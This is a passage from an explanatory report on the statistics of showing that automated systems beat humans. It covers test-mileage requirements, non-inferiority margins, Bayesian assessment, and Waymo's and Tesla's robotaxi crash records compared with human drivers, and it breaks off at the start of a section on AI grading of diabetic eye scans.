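| 80% | 1.6 million | 590 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 1.8 billion |
| 20% | 36 million | 13 billion |
| 10% | 150 million | 55 billion |

Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion rather than 13 billion for a 20% reduction in deaths because their formula is slightly simpler.

An advantage therefore shows up in the data sooner when it is large or the harm is frequent, and it shows up last for deaths. Driverless cars have followed this order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes in a comparison covering just 7.1 million miles. Researchers waited for 56.7 million miles before they split the result into 11 types of crash. The fleet reached 200 million miles in February 2026, according to Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing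 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which is about a third of the distance listed in the table for showing an 80% reduction in deaths.

The table treats the human rate as known. Testers who have to measure both rates need even more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from chatbot testing. By the rule of three, about 300 harmless answers in a row are enough to show that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. To tell a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

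### Non-inferiority and the choice of margin

No finite trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so when a machine only has to match people, researchers run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance on a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. In medicine, they usually assign patients at random to the old method or the new one, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in results. The new method passes if even the worst value in the interval is better than the margin. A large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening used this design.

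A trial can be much smaller if the regulator allows a generous margin. Suppose the regulator would accept a car with a death rate up to 20% higher than that of human drivers, and the car's rate is in fact 20% lower. The gap to be detected doubles, from 20% to 40% of the human rate, and the required test distance falls from 13 billion miles to under 4 billion. Kalra and Paddock mention this option briefly. It only helps if the car is better than people. If the two are equal, showing that the car is no more than 20% worse takes about 16 billion miles.

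Margins are easier to judge as numbers of people. In a hypothetical screening programme where 200 cancers a year are found between screenings, a 20% margin would allow up to 40 more. In the British mammogram study, the human reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of healthy women. Under the study's 5% margin on specificity, an AI that wrongly flagged 9%, nearly twice as many, could have passed if the study was large enough.

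Small losses can also add up. If each new system is allowed to be 10% worse than the one before, the fifth could be 61% worse than the original staff, even though each system passed its trial. Careless trials, in which trial staff mix up the groups or record outcomes badly, make the two methods look more alike than they are. This makes a new method less likely to pass an ordinary trial, but it can make a worse method more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial.

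### What can stand in for rare outcomes?

Because deaths take so long to accumulate, engineers look for more frequent events to count. One approach breaks a harm into the steps that lead to it. Suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason. Another car is close behind in one case in 10, a collision follows in one in 5 of those cases, and one in 50 of those collisions kills someone. These invented figures give one death per 2,500 false brakings. To keep such deaths below 1 per 100 million miles, the car must brake falsely less than once per 40,000 miles. By the rule of three, 120,000 miles without a false braking are enough to show this, compared with 300 million miles without a death. But an error in any of the three fractions changes the answer by the same factor, and the calculation covers only deaths from false braking. Betschinske and colleagues add that the usual version leaves out how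 uncertain each fraction is.

Another shortcut is to estimate crash rates from near misses. Engineers record how close the car came to a collision in each near miss, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which this matched real crash statistics with much less driving, though the results were sensitive to how closeness was measured. The method assumes that a crash is a near miss that went a little further. That is plausible when a car follows another too closely, but less so when it never detects a pedestrian.

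Engineers can stage a thousand dangerous moments in a simulator in an afternoon, but the results are only as good as the simulated cameras, roads and people. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulation that is too easy can hide real failures, while one with faults of its own can lead engineers to work on failures that would never happen on a road. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on this gap between simulation and reality, only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as what the sensors detect and how the car then behaves. Converting simulated failures into a rate per mile also requires a list of the situations a car will meet and how often, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

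Reconstructions of real accidents, like the fatal Arizona crashes that Waymo re-ran with its own system driving, can show whether the machine would have avoided people's crashes, but not whether it would cause new ones. They also require assumptions about what everyone else would have done. A similar problem arises when a safety system brakes and no crash follows. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome doesn't show the braking was necessary, so someone has to model what would have happened if the car had carried on. They also find that failure records that don't distinguish missed dangers from reactions to nothing can make safety claims dangerously optimistic, even when analysts try to be cautious.

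Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it.

### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before RAND wrote about cars. The most critical systems on an airliner must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, each such system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many of them.

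By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli published the same year, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Human driving is a much easier target, since 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour is about one death per 3.7 million hours. A large fleet can accumulate hours on that scale, but a test programme for a new aircraft can't come close to a billion hours.

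Littlewood and Strigini also express this limit as a probability. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the observer should put the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without a failure, that chance is 50% for another thousand hours and about one in a million for another billion.

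Finding and fixing faults isn't enough, because testers tend to find the common ones first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Writing several versions of a program and voting on their outputs helps less than one might hope, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

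Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the 1993 paper did not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, though many readers took it that way. They say that cheap computing has made far longer simulated tests possible, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is correct.

### Counting what engineers already know

Assessors already know something about a car before it is tested on the road, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. An assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test (the "prior") and updates them with the results. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so a convenient but unjustified one can make a system look safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses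 only beliefs that the assessor can defend, then assumes the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability is all on the car being slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 2.1. The very safe car would almost certainly complete the test without a death, so the test has to be long enough that the slightly more dangerous car would have only a 1 in 2.1 chance of doing the same. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

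The saving comes entirely from the 90%, which is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, the chance of success in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), for someone with no other information. To reach 90% this way, a company would need eight comparable cars that had all turned out to be 100 times as safe as people. Zhao and colleagues suggest other grounds for confidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can check by conventional methods and that stops the car when the learned software goes wrong. Such a system could justify some confidence, but probably not 90% confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as people.

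Under this method, after one death, the assessor with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion.

Another approach is to require less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that when regulators approve an aircraft type, they need confidence only in its first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months go well, the record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply the idea to self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. This approach limits how many people are exposed while confidence is low, though those people still bear the risk of testing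 whether the system is safe. It also relies on later aircraft or cars being the same as the earlier ones.

### When the software changes

Companies often update the software in self-driving cars, and a fix for one fault can introduce another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any update or retraining can invalidate earlier evidence. A strict standard would restart the mileage count after every update, though few people would insist on that for a small change.

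How much of the old version's record still counts depends on how sure we are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that gets an update after driving its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old version was very safe, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

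Evidence gathered under old conditions can be worth little under new ones, even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through a winter without failing and is about to drive through a summer. With 90% confidence that the summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

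Engineers can run new software on recordings from earlier drives, which is cheap and catches many mistakes. But the recorded traffic can't react to what the new software does, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the recordings may no longer be valid if the sensors also change.

Pooling the miles from all software versions hides bad releases. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles at 0.8 injury crashes per million, and a new release doubles that rate for its first 5 million miles. The fleet's overall rate rises by only about 5%. Analyzing the new release separately is better, but the company would need more than 10 million miles of data for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling. If it replaces its software every 5 million miles, a release that doubles the rate of injury crashes could be replaced before anyone could detect the increase from crash data.

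## Have driverless cars passed human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars are in far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers would be over the same distance on similar city streets. The evidence on deaths is thinner. No other operator of a large fleet publishes enough data for a comparison of the same quality, so most of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo's record.

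### Eleven years to driverless service

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. In its early years, a trained person sat at the wheel. A 2017 study estimated that these cars crashed 64% less often than ordinary drivers, but that figure reflects the person and the machine together.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists the driverless miles for each year through 2024. The later figures in this table are derived from Waymo's running totals.

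| Year | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 |
| 2021 | 328,000 |
| 2022 | 524,000 |
| 2023 | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 40 million |
| 2025 | about 121 million |
| January to June 2026 | about 101 million |

According to Waymo, the total had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. More than four-fifths of the June 2026 total therefore dates from 2025 or later.

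Waymo's fleet reached 7.1 million miles in 2023, and researchers found that it had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance. The cars had probably passed the average driver on that measure by then, about 14 years after the project began. Nobody can say more precisely when this happened, because the fleet drove less than a million miles in its first three years.

### Building a fair human baseline

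American companies must report crashes of their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Police records are the best broad source of crash data for human drivers. The two sets of records differ in what they count, so Waymo compares only outcomes that appear in both: a reported injury, an airbag going off, and a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the people hurt were inside or outside the car.

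Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A company's records count crashes the second way, since they list every crash that one of its cars was in. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the smaller number makes people look almost twice as safe as they are.

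NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This correction is a national average and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so human drivers probably look slightly safer on those measures than they are.

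The baseline includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo then weights it by where its cars drive. Suppose people in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each, so they average 4. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown needs a baseline of 5.2, the rate people would average over the same mix of streets.

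Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, which seems likely for a taxi service, the human baseline is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's results

The table gives the results for all 271.3 million miles.

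| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The calculation treats the human rates as exact because human drivers cover billions of miles, so chance hardly affects their rates. Errors in the corrections and weights matter more than chance for the injury figure, and the intervals don't allow for them.

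| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes: expected | Injury crashes: Waymo | Reduction | Serious crashes: expected | Serious crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 180 | 52 | 71% | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 553 | 55 | 90% | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 167 | 58 | 65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 68 | 11 | 84% | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 56 | 7 | 87% | 1.9 | 0 |

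Zero crashes show an improvement, by the rule of three, only where human drivers would have had at least three. Los Angeles easily meets this threshold, Austin barely does, and Atlanta does not.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, than the human baseline, which runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between a 65% reduction and a 90% one therefore comes from the baseline rather than from how the cars drove. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on whether its baseline is right.

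### Which crashes do the cars avoid?

The reduction is largest at intersections and in crashes that involve no other vehicle.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
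| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Drawn into another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but almost half of Waymo's. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by keeping its distance, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues counted these two kinds of crash separately in their own data. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with only 2 such crashes. They were rear-ended 40% less often, with an uncertainty interval from 65% less to 3% more.

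Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the federal reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. Nearly all the possible mistakes by Waymo's cars involved excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place. Such stops may contribute to some rear-end collisions, but if this happened often, Waymo's cars should be rear-ended more often than other cars, and the institute's data suggest they are rear-ended less often.

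Waymo writes the descriptions that this reading relies on. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* tested how far such wording can mislead by using a language model to classify the companies' accounts. The model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Even when the study used the points of contact instead, automated cars in the more serious rear-end crashes were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas the two roles are equally common for human drivers.

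### The Insurance Institute's count

Waymo's staff produce the company's figures and chose the corrections. Journals have reviewed the methods, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, but a separate team using different methods is a better check. The Insurance Institute, which car insurers fund, provided such a check in July 2026. It isn't wholly separate from Waymo, because two of its researchers had helped Waymo's staff and others write a checklist for such studies. It also relies on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as human drivers'.

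Waymo raises the human count to allow for unreported crashes, but Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the companies' count. They merged 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 into 977 incidents, which they cut to the 736 crashes mentioned earlier. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions to pick out the crashes a person would report to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted every "maybe" as a crash a person would report, which works against Waymo.

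This sorting left 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents. At the human rate, there would have been 203 over the same 50 million miles, which gives the 68% reduction, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgment about which incidents to count matters. If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would appear 83% higher than the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they set aside. As a check, they looked at how often the federal records mentioned police involvement. The records mentioned it for 16% of the incidents they dismissed, 42% of those they were unsure about and 68% of those they were sure about.

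*Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply a written version of the same test. The model classed 26.8% of a similar set of incidents as reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If the institute undercounted Waymo's crashes in that proportion, the true count would be about 79 and the reduction would be 61%. More crashes could have been missed because of omissions in the reports. In nearly half of the incidents where a federal form named a police agency, the model classed the crash as not reportable and the company's description never mentioned the police.

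| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 131 | 31 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 38 | 25 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 21 | 6 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 4% more |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is almost uninformative. The true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Even in San Francisco, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction in crashes could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

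### Why the two sets of figures differ

The institute's 68% reduction covers every crash a person would report, including those that only damage property, while Waymo's 82% covers crashes with injuries. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, nearly the same as Waymo's, even though the two teams handled unreported crashes in opposite ways.

In Phoenix, the institute used police records to estimate that human drivers have 1.33 injury crashes per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes gives 1.96, and Waymo's baseline is 1.95. The two figures are almost as close in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the same calculation raises the institute's rate from 1.27 to 1.87, but Waymo's baseline is 6.71, 3.6 times as high.

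Geography probably explains most of that gap. The institute's baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, because federal mileage figures are reported by urban area. During the study, Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco, where streets are denser and crashes more common, and its baseline reflects where its cars drive. If those streets are 3.6 times as risky as the wider area, the institute's 35% reduction would become about 82%.

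Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because comparing downtown robotaxis with suburban commuters isn't very informative. But the factor of 3.6 rests on Waymo's own modelling, and no outside team seems to have checked it by another method. If it is entirely wrong and San Francisco's baseline should be 1.87, the expected injury crashes across all five cities would fall from 1,024 to about 625, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 71%. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would lower the reduction to 57%. The 57% figure is unfair to Waymo, which has to report injuries that a human driver might not, but it would still mean that Waymo's cars had less than half the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

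### Insurance claims and newer cars

Some of Waymo's advantage could come from its cars rather than its software, because they are recent models with modern brakes and sensors, while the average driver's car is older. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test this using liability claims, in which other people seek money from a vehicle's insurer. The baseline was claims against human drivers, matched by postal code.

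A first study covered 3.8 million miles, in which Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A second covered 25.3 million miles and, Jang reports, found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. That implies human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Compared only with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Newer cars have fewer claims, but the difference is far too small to explain Waymo's record.

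Claims also roughly indicate fault, because an insurer usually pays when its driver was to blame. They come from a different source than the crash reports, so the two are unlikely to contain the same errors. But the injury result is based on only two claims, and the true reduction could be as low as about 70%. People can also file injury claims long after a crash, which makes the most recent miles look safer than they were. Waymo employees helped write the study.

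### Sober drivers and attentive drivers

All these comparisons use the average driver rather than a careful one. Waymo defends this choice by arguing that its cars replace the driving that actually happens. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with either average or careful drivers legitimate, and add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel, so their crash rate can only be estimated roughly. The human failings on Koopman's slide together account for at most 65% of road deaths. If the same share holds for serious injuries, removing those crashes would leave about 20 of the 58 serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 3, which is 85% fewer. Removing 65% of all injury crashes is probably too generous to human drivers, since drinking and speeding tend to make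 crashes worse as well as more frequent, but it would still leave 358, about twice Waymo's 183.

Waymo also uses a simulated attentive driver as a benchmark. Engineers fitted the model's response time to data on real people whose eyes were on the road when danger appeared. Like people, the model takes longer to respond when danger develops gradually. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* explains that before approving a new version of the software, Waymo compares it with the model on all collisions and on those that would cause injuries. The comparison covers only dangerous situations that another road user has started.

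In the fatal Arizona crashes described earlier, Waymo's system avoided 75% of collisions, somewhat more than this model did. Waymo's safety page now gives 82% for the system in its reconstructions of fatal crashes in the same town, and 100% when the system replaced the driver who started the crash. The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because speeding or drunk drivers start many fatal crashes, and an automated system can avoid starting those without driving especially well. The system's margin over the attentive driver is more informative, but it is much narrower than the margin over real drivers and comes from a small set of simulated crashes. The case that Waymo's cars have passed careful drivers is therefore weaker than the case that they have passed the average driver.

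### Freeways, empty cars and remote helpers

Neither study covers freeways, so the 82% figure shouldn't be applied to them. Waymo's cars didn't carry passengers on freeways without a driver during the institute's study, and the company says it still has too few freeway miles to compare. The cars' biggest advantage over people is at intersections, which would not help on freeways because they have no crossing traffic.

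Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside, so some of their crashes have no occupants to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes it examined, compared with 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. But they can't account for most of the fall in Waymo's crash rate. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Pedestrian injuries, which also don't depend on whether the car is occupied, fell by 93%.

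People at a remote centre can help a Waymo car in a confusing situation. According to Waymo, they answer the car's requests for information while the car still does the driving, and an outside audit found the arrangement in line with good practice. The crash figures therefore cover driving with remote help available. That is the right measure for deciding whether to allow the service, since the service includes the helpers, but it is less informative about how the software would perform without them.

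### What the deaths can show

At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo car with no driver. The first crash was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to *Waymo Crash Data*. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* calls it the first fatal crash of a driverless car with no one aboard. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, says a motorcyclist fell into the road after hitting the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then struck the rider and drove away, according to Waymo's statement in Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). A better-known death in Tempe, in 2018, involved an Uber test car with a person at the wheel.

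By Waymo's definitions, both crashes should be among the three it counts with a serious injury or death up to June 2026, which would leave only one other. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it judges that its cars have driven too few miles for one.

The institute's data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate that RAND used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time.

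With two failures, the 95% bound is 6.3 divided by the distance, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The bound would fall below the human rate at a total of about 286 million miles if there were no further deaths. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet could have reached that total in July. This would still be weak proof that the cars have a lower death rate, because the human rate comes from wider urban areas than the ones Waymo serves, and checking repeatedly until the bound falls below that rate makes a chance result more likely. A third death would also raise the required total to about 350 million miles.

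### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety reports, the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and so would have had three or four over the same distance.

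The comparison is less exact than the headline suggests. The 14 crashes include one in which a car backed into something at 1 mile per hour and another in which a bus hit a stationary car, and few people would report such contacts. Gioino also puts Tesla's crash rate at eight times that of the average American, based on a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. That is close to the national rate of crashes, but the comparable rate counts crashed vehicles and is one per 300,000 miles. On the other hand, these cars had a person aboard who could step in, so the software alone might have done worse.

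Waymo's raw record is a better comparison. Its driverless cars had 372 incidents in 50 million miles, most of them trivial, or 7.4 per million miles, against 17.5 for Tesla. For nearly all of Waymo's period, federal rules required companies to report even the lightest contact. A higher damage threshold took effect in June 2025, which should have favoured Tesla. The fleets drove in different places, and Tesla's 14 crashes are a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

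Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, its AI chief told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an event show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 7.9 per million miles, or one per 127,000 miles. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, at the rates Waymo uses for Austin.

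| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury crash | 3.25 | 1.2 | 920,000 |
| Airbag deployed | 2.32 | 0.9 | 1.3 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.06 | 18 million |

Human drivers would have a 29% chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash, and a 94% chance of doing so without a serious one. The statement is consistent with a car that drives better than people and with one that drives considerably worse.

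"Notable" also leaves out a lot. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes in each of May, June and July in the federal reports, nine in August and six in September, or 24 in nearly 2 million driverless miles. The miles grew faster than the crashes, although Motorhead presents the counts as a decline in safety. If Tesla's July figure covers the miles to the end of June, the rate fell from about 16 reported crashes per million miles up to June to about 11 from July to September. The overall rate of 12 per million is still above Waymo's 7.4.

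Motorhead mentions only one driverless Tesla crash with an injury. It may be the case in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour and a rider reported seeking medical care. At Waymo's Austin baseline, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, and the chance of one or none would be about 1%. At the institute's uncorrected police rate, they would have had about three, and that chance rises to 22%. Tesla's early injury record is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the baseline, and its fleet has driven less than a hundredth of Waymo's distance.

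Remote operators also do some of the driving. In five Tesla crashes, three of them since January, a remote operator was steering when the car hit something. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. When remote staff take the controls in difficult spots, a fleet's record gives less evidence of what its software can do alone.

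Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that both injury crashes happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver aboard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a complaint of speeding near schools, puts Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars in October.

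### Fleets that publish no mileage

Federal rules don't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, and Tesla gives out occasional totals. IIHS says that without such figures nobody can tell how often other companies' vehicles crash. Cruise, the General Motors company that was once Waymo's main rival, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for IIHS to count before it ended driverless operations in October 2023. Waymo had 64. IIHS couldn't say which company's cars crashed more often per mile because it didn't have Cruise's mileage.

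Data on the smaller American fleets are also incomplete. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, reported two. Some of the vehicles in these crashes had a safety driver aboard. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones.

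Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares kinds of crash rather than crash rates. In serious rear-end crashes, cars from companies other than Waymo hit the vehicle ahead about a seventh as often as they were hit from behind, with an uncertainty interval from never to almost half as often. This suggests that these companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead, though they could still crash more often overall than human drivers do.

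China has the other very large fleet. Understanding AI reports that Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had covered more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that censors remove posts about automated cars crashing or getting into trouble.

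Only a few Chinese robotaxi crashes have had much coverage abroad, but that doesn't show that the cars are safe. Even at Waymo's low rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have had about 79 injury crashes over that distance.

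## Has AI passed the people who grade eye scans for diabetes?

The best AI systems find serious diabetic eye disease about as reliably as trained human graders, but most of them flag more healthy eyes. American regulators have allowed a system to make this decision alone since 2018, but in England people still grade every photograph.

### How people grade the photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors call this diabetic retinopathy and divide it into three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges form in the vessels and may leak, usually without affecting sight. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, bleeding and other damage become more widespread. In proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow, and these can bleed and detach the retina. Diabetes can also make the centre of the retina swell (maculopathy),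 which blurs central vision.

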